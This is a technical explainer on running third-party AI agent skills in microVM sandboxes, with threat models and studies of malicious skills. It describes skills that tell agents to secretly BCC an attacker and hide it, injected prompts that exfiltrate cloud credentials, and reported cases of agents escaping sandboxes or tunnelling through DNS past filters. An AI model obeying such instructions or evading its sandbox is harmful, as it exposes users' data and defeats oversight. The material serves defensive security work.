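# Running third-party AI agent skills in microVMs: threat models, testing and cost compared with containers

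## Agent skills and the sandboxes that hold them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model picks an action, software called the agent program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, are both agent programs. An agent skill is a folder with an instruction file and, often, scripts, which an agent program loads to do one kind of task. Anyone can publish a skill, so the person who installs one is often running a stranger's code. A sandbox can keep that code away from the operating system and files of the computer it protects, called the host. A microVM, which is a very small virtual machine, is one of several kinds of sandbox.

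### From folder to running script

The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file in a skill, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The rest of the file holds instructions in ordinary language, with no rules about their form. A skill may also include folders alongside SKILL.md for scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

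An invented skill, invoice-reader, will serve as the worked example throughout. It reads PDF invoices from a project folder, fetches exchange rates from one web service and writes a spreadsheet. It consists of SKILL.md and one Python script, `scripts/read_invoices.py`. Its SKILL.md could look like this:

```
---
name: invoice-reader
description: Reads PDF invoices, converts the totals to euros and
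  writes a spreadsheet. Use when the user asks to list or total invoices.
---

Run: uv run scripts/read_invoices.py --in <project>/invoices
     --out <project>/totals.xlsx
Then report how many invoices the script read and which ones failed.
```

At the start of a session, the agent program searches a few known directories for folders that contain SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for developers, lists the usual places as one directory inside the current project and one in the user's home directory. Anyone who copies a code repository from the internet also copies its skills, so the guide suggests loading project skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. It also describes a "universal convention" that a project's skill takes precedence when two skills share a name. In Claude Code, the user's personal copy takes precedence instead,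 according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, so a tester who has two copies of invoice-reader installed should check which one ran.

The agent program then puts the name and description of every skill it found into the model's prompt, using roughly 50 to 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). The instructions stay on disk. When the user asks for a list of this month's invoices, the model compares the request with the descriptions and picks invoice-reader. The agent program then loads the body of SKILL.md into the model's context, the text the model works from. Reference files are loaded only if the instructions point to them. Loading skills in stages lets users keep dozens installed while using few tokens. It also means that the model chooses a skill based on text the skill's author wrote.

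The agent program then runs the script in a shell, where it opens the PDFs and prints a summary. The model normally receives only what the script prints, including any error messages. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* states that the script's code "never enters the context window". A model with file access could read the script first, but the ordinary procedure does not include this step. If `read_invoices.py` copied the user's SSH key to a server abroad and then printed "14 invoices read", the model would receive only that message. Even a model that is good at recognising malicious instructions cannot refuse to run a script because of malicious code it has not read.

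Some of the code a skill runs may not be in its folder. In the example, `uv run` downloads and installs the libraries listed at the top of a script, then starts the script. Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills* recommends this pattern for its convenience. A user who reads every file in invoice-reader before installing it will not have read the PDF library, which `uv run` downloads the first time the script runs.

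Claude Code adds another route by which code can run unseen. A SKILL.md may contain a shell command behind an exclamation mark, and Claude Code executes it and pastes in the output before the model gets the text. Claude Code does not ask the user about these commands. Outside its automatic mode it cancels the skill if no rule permits the command, but the skill's own header can supply that permission through a field named `allowed-tools`. (Skills that reach the user's machine through a claude.ai account are an exception: Claude Code does not run such commands from them there.)

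A reviewer should not count `allowed-tools` as a restriction, despite its name. In Claude Code, the field approves the listed tools in advance and leaves all others available, subject to the user's normal settings. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read the field. The paper traces this to the specification, which lets an author declare tools but does not tell an agent program what to do with the declaration.

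### How a skill differs from an MCP server

Skills differ from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an older way of extending agents that dates from November 2024. An MCP server is a running program that offers a set of named operations, each with defined parameters. The agent program sends it a structured request and gets a result back. If the exchange rates in the example came from an MCP server, the server might offer an operation `get_rate` that takes a currency and a date. The model could influence the lookup only by setting those two values.

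A skill has no such interface. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) stress in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, while the model chooses the actual tool calls at run time. The same skill can therefore produce different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. For invoice-reader, the single command in SKILL.md is only a good guess at what will happen. If the script fails on a scanned invoice, the model may well install a text-recognition program and try again.

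Skills and MCP servers also differ in where their code runs. An MCP server is a separate process that may run on another company's machine or on the user's own machine with the user's permissions. A script bundled with a skill runs in whatever shell the agent program uses for its commands, so a sandbox for skills has to enclose that shell. A draft extension to MCP, documented as experimental on the Go package index pkg.go.dev, lets a server deliver skill folders as readable files, but any scripts in those folders still need somewhere to run.

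### The format and its registries in 2026

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, released the specification as an open standard that December and later handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Li and colleagues count several dozen products that have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. The standard has six header fields and requires only the name and description. Claude Code accepts many more, but skills that use those extra fields fail to upload to claude.ai or Anthropic's API.

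The registries have grown much faster than the format. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, a public listing where users can install a skill with one command, showed 1,522,971 skills in September 2026. The most popular, a skill for finding other skills, had 3.5 million installs. OpenClaw has its own marketplace, ClawHub.

Skills get little review before publication. Li and colleagues write that the major marketplaces require no security review, whereas the store for ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier extension system that OpenAI closed in 2024, used both automated and human checks. ClawHub added automated scanning after researchers reported malicious skills in February 2026, according to Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the scanners had missed.

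Anthropic advises using only skills that you wrote yourself or obtained from Anthropic. That is sound, but it rules out nearly everything in a directory of one and a half million skills. OpenClaw advises users in its documentation to treat third-party skills as untrusted code, according to TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* Anyone who wants to use the public registries therefore needs to decide where to run untrusted code.

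### Where skills run

The specification leaves this open, and Anthropic's own products differ. Through the API, a skill runs in a container on the provider's machines, with no network access and no way to install packages. On claude.ai, it may have full, partial or no network access, depending on user or administrator settings. In Claude Code on a laptop, it has, in Anthropic's words, "the same network access as any other program on the user's computer".

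On the API, invoice-reader would fail when it tried to fetch exchange rates, or perhaps earlier if the container lacked its PDF library. On the laptop it would work at once, and so would a malicious version. Claude Code has modes that restrict file and network access, but the user has to turn them on.

OpenClaw and similar agents are the harder case. Pirch and colleagues describe them as running in environments that the user controls, with access to the API keys, account credentials and local files they need to handle mail, calendars and other accounts. No provider isolates the skill from the machine, so whoever operates the agent has to do it.

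### Kernels, containers and microVMs

A **process** is a running program together with its memory. Starting `read_invoices.py` creates one. The **kernel**, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and enforces the rules on what each process may access. A process cannot read a disk or use a network card directly, so it makes a **system call**, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or send data. The kernel checks the request against the rights of the user who started the process, so a script that an agent program launches on a laptop can generally open any file that the laptop's owner can.

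A **container** is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the system, with its own file tree, process list and network. Docker is the best-known tool for making them. The processes inside still send their system calls to the host's kernel. As Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains, a flaw in that kernel could allow an escape, in which sandboxed code could read, write or run things on the host without permission.

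A **user-space kernel** is a program that runs between the sandboxed process and the host kernel. It handles the process's system calls itself and passes few on to the host. gVisor is the main example.

A **virtual machine** goes further and gives the sandboxed code what looks like a whole computer. It uses processor features that let a second operating system, with its own kernel, run beside the first. Everything inside the virtual machine is called the guest. The **virtual machine monitor** (VMM) is the program on the host that creates the virtual machine and supplies its devices, such as a disk and a network card. A **microVM** is a virtual machine with very few of these devices, so it starts quickly and uses little memory. Firecracker, a VMM built for this purpose, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, according to Anthropic. If invoice-reader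 ran in a microVM, its system calls would go to the guest's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel would not directly expose the host.

### What invoice-reader needs and what it could reach

Each of these boundaries has to let something through for the skill to work. The table compares what invoice-reader needs with what it could reach if it ran on a developer's laptop under the user's account, without a sandbox.

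| | What the task needs | What the script could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The PDFs in one folder and the skill's own files | Every file the user can read, including cloud keys, Git passwords and private keys |
| Writing | One spreadsheet, plus temporary files | Every file the user can change, including other skills |
| Network | One exchange-rate service, and a package registry on the first run | Any internet address, and other machines on the office network |
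| Secrets | At most one key for the exchange-rate service | Every token in the user's files and in the agent program's environment |
| Programs | Python with a PDF library and a spreadsheet library | Every program the user can start |
| Time | A few seconds per run | As long as a background process survives |

The skill's header doesn't contain the information in the middle column. The format has an optional `compatibility` field, where an author might write "requires internet access", but no field for listing addresses or folders. Li and colleagues point out that without a binding statement of what a skill needs, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough. For invoice-reader, the operator has to work out which addresses and folders it needs by reading the script and watching it run.

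For the first row, sharing only the `invoices` subfolder instead of the whole project folder avoids most of the risk of exposing credentials. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose them, and lists `.env` files, which often hold database passwords and API keys, among the things to remove before giving access.

A script with write access can do damage that outlasts the task. Agent programs load standing instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md when they start, so a script that adds a line to one of them can change how the agent behaves in later sessions, even if nobody uses invoice-reader again.

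The invoice-reader skill can also be exploited when its author has done nothing wrong. Its script prints text from invoices, such as supplier names and payment notes, into the model's context, and that text comes from outside the company. A supplier could write a payment note that reads like an instruction to the agent. If the model followed it, the resulting commands would run with the same access as the script.

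## What malicious skills have been found to do

In most documented attacks, the skill's own author wrote the harmful code or instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large count of malicious skills based on how skills behave when they run.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026 the team downloaded 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two registries that list skills from public GitHub repositories. A scanner searched every script and SKILL.md for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads API keys or commands that download and immediately run a program. Because harmful instructions can be worded in any way, the team also had a language model, GPT-5.2, read the instruction files. That left 4,287 candidates.

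The team ran each candidate in a Docker container that held fake API and SSH keys, and recorded its network traffic, system calls and file changes. Each skill ran three to five times on different inputs, with a time limit of 60 seconds. The tests found suspicious behavior in 762 cases, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. Two team members then reviewed those cases separately, and a skill counted as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the others they reviewed were legitimate security tools, which handle passwords and probe systems by design. The registries have since removed all 157.

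The 0.16% figure is a lower bound, and the data do not support an upper one. When the researchers re-examined 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed, about 1.9% were real attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. At that rate, the full set of unconfirmed candidates would include roughly 80 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that never fired during the test, and the researchers do not estimate how many of those skills would have done harm. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

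The 157 skills had 632 separate findings, about four per skill. Downloading and running a remote script accounted for 25.2% of the findings, text that manipulates the agent's behaviour for 18.8%, and credential harvesting for 17.7%. Because one skill can have several findings, these shares understate how many skills use each technique. Of the 157 skills, 118 download and run outside code, and 115 have hidden features, meaning abilities that nobody could infer from the documentation. The most common hidden feature is a network address that the documentation does not mention. A tester can check for this easily in invoice-reader, which should contact only one exchange-rate service and a package registry.

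One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills, each imitating a different brand. All 85 share 26 identical lines of text, including a claim that credentials are never transmitted. Nearly all of them combine credential harvesting with remote script execution, a combination found in only 5 of the other 72 skills. The percentages above therefore reflect this publisher's methods at least as much as those of malicious skills in general.

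SKILL.md files contained 84.2% of the findings, and executable files contained only 8.5%, or about 54. There were 159 cases of remote script execution, so many of them must be commands in SKILL.md for the agent or the user to run. A reviewer who reads only the scripts will miss these commands. The high share of findings in SKILL.md therefore does not mean that most attacks work by persuading the model.

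### Why the counts for ClawHub are so much higher

Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills had professional-looking documentation with a "prerequisites" section that told users to download a program or paste a command into a terminal. On a Mac, the command installed Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive so that antivirus software could not scan its contents.

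A microVM around the agent does not protect a user who follows such instructions, because the user runs the malware on the host, in their own terminal.

By 16 February 2026, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, while ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* (2026) reports almost 900, nearly 20% of the roughly 5,000 skills in the registry at the time.

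The widely repeated claim that "over 800 skills, a fifth of the registry" were malicious was true for a few weeks at most. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes it from a Cisco blog post of 23 March 2026 that announced a security product and gave neither a method nor a source for the figure. The percentage matches Bitdefender's estimate, which dates from when the registry was small. On Koi's larger count of the registry, 824 skills come to about 8%. By March, ClawHub had hosted more than 30,000 skills, according to *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and 800 would be under 3% of that. Another Cisco post used Koi's original figure of 11.9%.

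| Count | Where | Malicious | Out of | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% | Behaviour in a container, then two reviewers |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, 2026 | 400 | 150,108 | 0.27% | Scanner, then manual review |
| Koi, first count | ClawHub, early 2026 | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% | Audit of every skill |
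| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | 824 | over 10,700 | about 8% | Continued scanning |
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, early 2026 | almost 900 | about 5,000 | nearly 20% | The company's own scanner |

Much of the gap comes from how the registries get their skills. SkillsMP and skills.rest collect them from GitHub automatically, so they hold many ordinary skills that nobody submitted. On ClawHub people upload skills, and Li and colleagues note that any account more than a week old could publish. Bitdefender found one user with 354 malicious packages and another who added a new one every few minutes. In a registry of a few thousand skills, an attacker with an upload script can quickly change the percentage of malicious skills. The same 354 packages would be about 0.36% of the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected. They also collected theirs in January, before Bitdefender saw the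 rapid uploads in early February.

The counts also rest on different standards of proof. Liu and colleagues counted only skills that misbehaved when run in a container. A ClawHavoc skill may do nothing until a person pastes the command, so a 60-second automated run could easily miss it. Bitdefender's total comes from a scan, and the company analysed only about 400 of the packages in depth.

These rates don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because attackers try to make their skills easy to find. Koi listed 29 skills whose names imitate ClawHub's own command-line tool, and Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill that reached the top of its category. They also cite a report by Zenity Labs, a security company, on a campaign in July 2026 that passed 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

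### Code, instructions and the registry

A skill can do harm through its scripts, the agent instructions in SKILL.md, or a compromised delivery channel.

Koi found harmful code in polymarket-all-in-one, a skill for searching a prediction market. The search worked, but an extra line inside the search function, around line 180 of the script, downloaded a command from the attacker's server and ran it. That command opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The extra line ran whenever the user searched the market, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would not have found it.

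The Email Skill in the study by Liu and colleagues relied on written instructions rather than a malicious program. Its SKILL.md told the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient on messages to several people. The file also told the agent not to ask the user's permission and included the instruction "do NOT mention in conversation". The agent would have sent the copies with its own mail tool, from the user's account. A microVM cannot prevent this if the agent has permission to send mail, because the mail server receives an ordinary message. Skills that override the agent's instructions in this way are less common than skills that fetch outside code. The study found 24 of them among the 157, and 8 of those also fetched outside code.

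Attackers often use the text of a skill to get code running. *Cyber Brief 26-06* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, describes a fake OpenClaw skill called DeepSeek-Claw that tricked developers and agents into following malicious installation steps. These installed GhostLoader or Remcos, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. CERT-EU was summarising public reports and had not investigated the case itself. The security company Zscaler identified the campaign in March 2026, according to VPN Central's *Fake OpenClaw DeepSeek skill uses AI agent workflows to install Remcos RAT* (2026).

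An attacker can also take over a trusted publisher's account. Bitdefender reports that a GitHub account dating from 2016 uploaded both clean and malicious skills to ClawHub, and treats that mix as a hallmark of a stolen account. Bitdefender infers the theft from the upload history, so the evidence is weaker than for the other two cases. Such a takeover can reach existing users. Li and colleagues point out that a user's approval applies to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version, so a changed skill keeps the trust that the old one earned. They cite the security company Snyk, which found skills that were harmless at first but built to receive a malicious payload once enough people had installed them.

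Removing a malicious skill from the registry does not remove copies that already exist elsewhere. In the July 2026 campaign, the hosting platforms took down the malicious entries within twelve hours of being told about them, but copies remained in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listings, and on the machines of people who had installed the skills.

### A finer classification

*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, by Li and colleagues, divides the threats into seven categories and 19 scenarios. The categories fall into three layers: how a malicious skill reaches the user and gains trust, what it does while it runs, and how its effects spread or last. The table applies each category to invoice-reader.

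| Layer | Category | What it could mean for invoice-reader |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and trust | Supply chain compromise | A copy named `invoice-readr` rises to the top of the search results |
| | Consent abuse | The user approves a PDF tool, and the approval also covers whatever the next version does |
| Attack while running | Prompt injection | SKILL.md, or a payment note in a PDF, tells the agent to forward the invoices |
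| | Code execution | The script, or a library it downloads, runs an attacker's program |
| | Data exfiltration | The script sends the user's cloud keys to an outside server |
| Lasting and spreading effects | Persistence | A new line in CLAUDE.md still steers the agent after the user deletes the skill |
| | Multi-agent propagation | The script's summary carries instructions to a second agent that books payments |

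The authors combined reported attacks with scenarios they derived from the format's design, and marked which were which. The theft of environment variables, for instance, is listed because the design allows it. They judged that nine of the 19 scenarios can be reduced without changing the skill specification, eight require a change to it, and two remain open problems: harmful instructions that a skill's author writes into SKILL.md, and copies that remain after a takedown.

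### Credentials that leak by accident

Some skills expose secrets unintentionally. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled a tenth of the skills in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, 17,022 in total. Scanning reduced these to 3,156 candidates. The team then had Claude Code run each candidate in a container with fake keys, marked so that any leaked key could be traced to one skill. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary request and three times on material with a planted instruction, such as a web page containing an instruction for the agent to output the API key.

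After manual review, the researchers concluded that 520 skills leaked credentials. They judged 83 malicious and blamed carelessness for the other 437. More than half of those 437 behaved normally on ordinary requests but leaked the key when the planted text included a request for it.

Most of the problems found in the careless skills, 1,007 of 1,371 (73.5%), came from leftover debugging lines. Developers often print a value while testing to check it. This is mostly harmless on their own machine, but in a skill the printed value goes to the model. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access tokens this way.

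The same thing could happen with invoice-reader. If its author had left in a line that printed the settings, the key for the exchange-rate service would enter the context on every run. No type of sandbox prevents this by itself, because the agent program has to receive the script's output. An attacker would still have to extract the key, for example with an instruction hidden in an invoice. The authors call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable, but they count any skill that exposed a credential while running, whether or not the credential was stolen.

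Another 249 problems, in 107 skills, were keys or passwords written directly into the published files. These usually put the skill's developer at risk, because anyone can now use the developer's account. After developers removed the secrets, the same credentials remained in more than 50 copies of the repositories. In 72% of the hardcoded cases, the project history showed signs of AI-assisted coding. This may be only weak evidence about AI tools, since the paper gives no comparable figure for skills without leaks.

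The 83 malicious skills are about 0.5% of the sample. A month earlier, Liu and colleagues had confirmed fewer than 0.2% of the skills on the same registry as malicious. The two teams share most of their members, so different definitions of "malicious" probably don't explain the gap. The later study ran its candidates with a full agent for up to two minutes, which may have revealed more malicious behaviour.

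### What scanning before installation misses

Scanning takes few resources, and some attacks leave obvious traces. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that reads a skill without running it and scores it on suspicious commands, unusual byte patterns, the flow of data from secrets to the network, odd combinations of libraries, and mismatches between the description and the code. They tested it on 2,000 real skills that they assumed were harmless and 266 malicious ones that they had made themselves, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. It caught 62% of the malicious skills.

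| Attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outside server | 28 | 92.9% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 44.8% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 41.7% |
| Running a remote script | 29 | 27.6% |
| Tampering with the user's environment settings | 9 | 22.2% |
| Destroying files on the host | 11 | 0% |

The scanner detected data theft well because few legitimate skills read a secret, encode it and send it away. It had nothing to detect in malicious deletion, because a script that wipes a user's project folder calls the same standard function as one that cleans up its own temporary files, and the two differ only in intent. Prompt injection is written in ordinary prose, and the samples the scanner did catch also contained code blocks.

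Some of these groups are very small. Zero detections out of 11 is compatible with a true detection rate of nearly one in four, so the table identifies weak spots more reliably than it measures how weak they are. Invented attacks may also be easier to detect than a determined attacker's.

Ou and colleagues tested existing scanners on the 157 real malicious skills and 299 harmless ones. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner missed 93% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's missed 84%. Both did better on MalSkillBench, a larger test set, but still missed 74% and 52%. Scanners that used a language model varied widely. Tencent's, the best-balanced existing one, missed 13% of the 157 and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless skills. The researchers' own system, SKILLLITE, missed 26% and wrongly flagged 5%. Most of these tests used a small model that runs locally, so a stronger one might well do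 better.

False alarms are a bigger problem than they look because malicious skills are rare in most registries. At the rate Liu and colleagues found, a batch of 10,000 skills would contain 16 malicious ones. With the error rates above, Tencent's scanner would catch 14 of them but also flag about 1,670 harmless skills. SKILLLITE would catch 12 and flag about 480 harmless ones. Somebody then has to review every flagged skill, or the user learns to ignore the warnings.

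Attackers can also spread an attack over several files, so that each step looks plausible until a reader connects them. Wang and colleagues describe a skill that looks like a troubleshooting tool. SKILL.md has the agent prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to it, and a script uploads the result.

Better scanners may solve that problem, but they cannot check code published after the scan. If invoice-reader does not pin the version of its PDF library, `uv run` may install a malicious version released later. Scanners also cannot check text that the agent fetches while it works. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills pointed the agent to untrusted outside sources for instructions.

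Chen, Ji and colleagues recommend a fast scan first, then a language model's review of doubtful cases, with a sandbox as the last layer. A sandbox can limit an attack without recognising it. If `read_invoices.py` tried to delete the user's home directory, a scanner might well pass the script, but in a sandbox given only the `invoices` folder, the user could lose only the invoices.

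## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a short document that lists what the operator wants to protect, who or what might attack and with what skill, where the boundaries run, which parts the operator trusts, and which attacks are out of scope. The operator writes it before picking a sandbox, because an operator who writes it afterwards tends to describe whatever the chosen sandbox already does. For example, a sandbox that receives only the `invoices` folder still leaves the invoices exposed, and the threat model settles whether the user can accept that, given what the invoices contain and who might want them.

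### What to protect

Files and keys on the host come to mind first, but the list for invoice-reader is longer:

- the user's keys, passwords and private files
- the invoices, which show what the company buys, from whom and at what price
- files that steer later sessions, such as CLAUDE.md and the other installed skills
- accounts the agent can act through, such as the user's email
- the laptop's memory, disk and processor time, and any paid service the agent calls
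- other people's systems, which a script could attack from the user's network

The last item is easy to forget. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, with the explicit goal of preventing a hostile agent from using the sandbox to attack others. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after exploiting a chain of flaws to escape their sandbox.

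Details that identify the user belong on the list too. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenClaw in a sandbox with no outside network access except to language models, and asked it to learn what it could about its surroundings. It worked out the institute's name and the operator's full name, and mapped part of the cloud infrastructure. Some clues came from domain names in the network settings and certificates. An attacker could use such details to write a convincing fake email.

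A threat model is more useful if it marks which losses the user can reverse. A user can replace a stolen API key in minutes but cannot recall leaked invoices.

### Why designs treat the whole sandbox as hostile

An attack could start with a malicious skill, an instruction hidden in an invoice, a user's mistake or a model that takes a harmful shortcut. Most sandbox designs published in 2026 don't distinguish between these causes. Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary, with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever turned it hostile. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), which describes a sandbox built on Firecracker, assumes that the attacker controls the agent, everything it runs and every byte that leaves the guest.

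A good boundary works the same way whatever causes the harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. If credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't leak from it in any of these cases.

The causes also overlap. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt contained instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The model followed these instructions in 24 of 25 attempts. An attacker's text, a user's mistake and the model's compliance all contributed to the attack, so a threat model limited to malicious skills would have missed it.

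Sometimes there is no attacker. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in DNS requests, which computers normally use to look up website addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover DNS.

Treating the guest as hostile also means giving little weight to controls that run inside it. If `read_invoices.py` gained control of the guest's kernel, it could switch off a firewall running there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Only two of them work from outside the guest's kernel and would survive an agent with full control of the guest.

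### Four grades of attacker

The operator still has to decide how capable a hostile skill might be. Four grades are enough for most purposes.

| Grade | What it does | What it can do against a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Careless skill | Deletes the wrong folder or prints an API key | Damages or exposes what it has been given, without trying to get out |
| Ordinary credential thief | Searches the usual places for keys and sends them to a server | Uses any file and network access that the sandbox allows |
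| Skilled author with known exploits | Runs published attack code | Escapes if the host lacks a security update or the operator has misconfigured the sandbox |
| Author who finds new flaws with AI help | Searches the kernel or the VMM for unknown flaws | May escape even from a fully updated sandbox |

None of the malicious skills described in the previous section needed a kernel flaw, because their victims' agents already had access to the files the attackers wanted. Agents still usually have this kind of access. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. As more people use sandboxes, attackers will have more reason to try to escape from them.

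Known exploits have also become cheaper to use. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* by Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to carry out attacks and were built for authorised security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

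The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploit, and it judged that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. They do let attackers work faster, more persistently and at lower cost. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. The NCSC studied attacks on organisations in general, not skill sandboxes. But an ordinary thief who can have an agent try every published exploit is much closer to the third grade than before.

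Sandbox operators sometimes make attacks easier by running an outdated VMM. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products and found that one microVM product had not updated its VMM for at least 471 days and had missed fixes for two serious flaws.

Evidence for the fourth grade is more mixed. The head of the NCSC said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that AI was speeding up both discovery and repair. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Many kernel flaws are probably useless for escaping a sandbox, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can find and combine flaws well enough to escape one.

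A skill's author may not need to know how to escape a sandbox. SKILL.md could tell the agent to look for a way out, and the model would supply the expertise if it complied. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark for measuring how well models can escape.

For invoice-reader on an ordinary laptop, the third grade is a sensible minimum. The fourth belongs in the threat model if the machine can reach something especially valuable, such as a company's payment system, or if it runs code for many customers.

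The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. The operator should therefore revisit the attacker's grade more often than the list of things to protect.

### The host boundary and the network boundary

Prasakis describes two boundaries around a sandbox. The south boundary covers everything that passes between the sandbox and its host, the computer it runs on. It protects the host from actions such as installing malware or deleting files, so the threat runs only from the sandbox to the host.

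The north boundary lies between the sandbox and the network and covers traffic with every other machine, including those in the same office. It keeps data in the sandbox from leaking and protects outsiders from a hostile agent. A web page or a downloaded package can also attack the sandbox across this boundary.

A sandbox can protect well against one threat but poorly against another. For example, a microVM with unrestricted internet access may protect the host's kernel very well while still letting the script upload every invoice.

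Drawing the boundaries means listing everything that crosses them. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a guide to one microVM product, gives an example. The sandbox can receive the project's files, anything the user imports, such as a skill, and network traffic that the current policy allows. It cannot access the host's processes, Docker service or other files.

The list also depends on where the agent program runs. Anthropic first ran Cowork's agent loop inside the virtual machine, but the whole product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some needed to work with programs there. A user who knows only that Cowork "runs in a virtual machine" could easily assume that those servers run inside it too.

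For invoice-reader, suppose that the agent program runs on the laptop and every shell command runs in a microVM. Four things then cross the boundaries:

| Crossing | Boundary | Into the sandbox | Out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Host | The command from SKILL.md | The script's printed output, which the model reads |
| Files | Host | The PDFs | The spreadsheet |
| Exchange rates | Network | Rates | Currencies and dates |
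| Packages | Network | The PDF and spreadsheet libraries | Requests for named packages |

Prasakis's goal for the host boundary covers only the part of the file system that the user has not shared with the sandbox. The script can damage anything it can write to in a shared folder, however strong the virtual machine is.

### AISI's three axes

The two boundaries leave out the tools that an agent can use outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* includes them in a scheme for grading the sandboxes in which researchers test AI models. The scheme has three axes:

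- **Tooling** covers which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- **Host** covers how well the sandbox keeps the model from escaping or damaging the host.
- **Network** covers which outside systems the model can contact.

A grade gives a number for each axis, as in T0.H2.N2. Andronchik and Lokhmakov use that grade for a single operator who runs untrusted code on infrastructure they own and trust. The grade is convenient shorthand for isolation, but it doesn't cover the attacker's skill or the value of the data, so two operators with the same grade may need different sandboxes.

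The host axis also covers several concerns, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov split into four questions: how hard it is to escape, what the code can learn about the host, whether the operator can add further protections, and how quickly security fixes arrive. A product can do well on one and badly on another, so they don't combine the results into a single score.

In AISI's toolkit, the program that controls the test runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. AISI warns that a sandboxed agent might one day attack this program through what it sends back. The same risk applies to invoice-reader, because the agent program on the laptop has to process whatever the script prints.

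### What the operator trusts

Ghosh trusts the host, the person who approves connections on it, and a separate program that decides and signs each action. Ghosh treats everything in the microVM as untrusted, including the helper program that Ghosh's system installs there.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) trusts much less. It assumes that the attacker has taken over the guest's kernel and that the host's operating system and VMM may also be malicious. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and the program that enforces the rules in another, and uses processor features to protect both from the host. The design still relies on the processor, its firmware and the second virtual machine.

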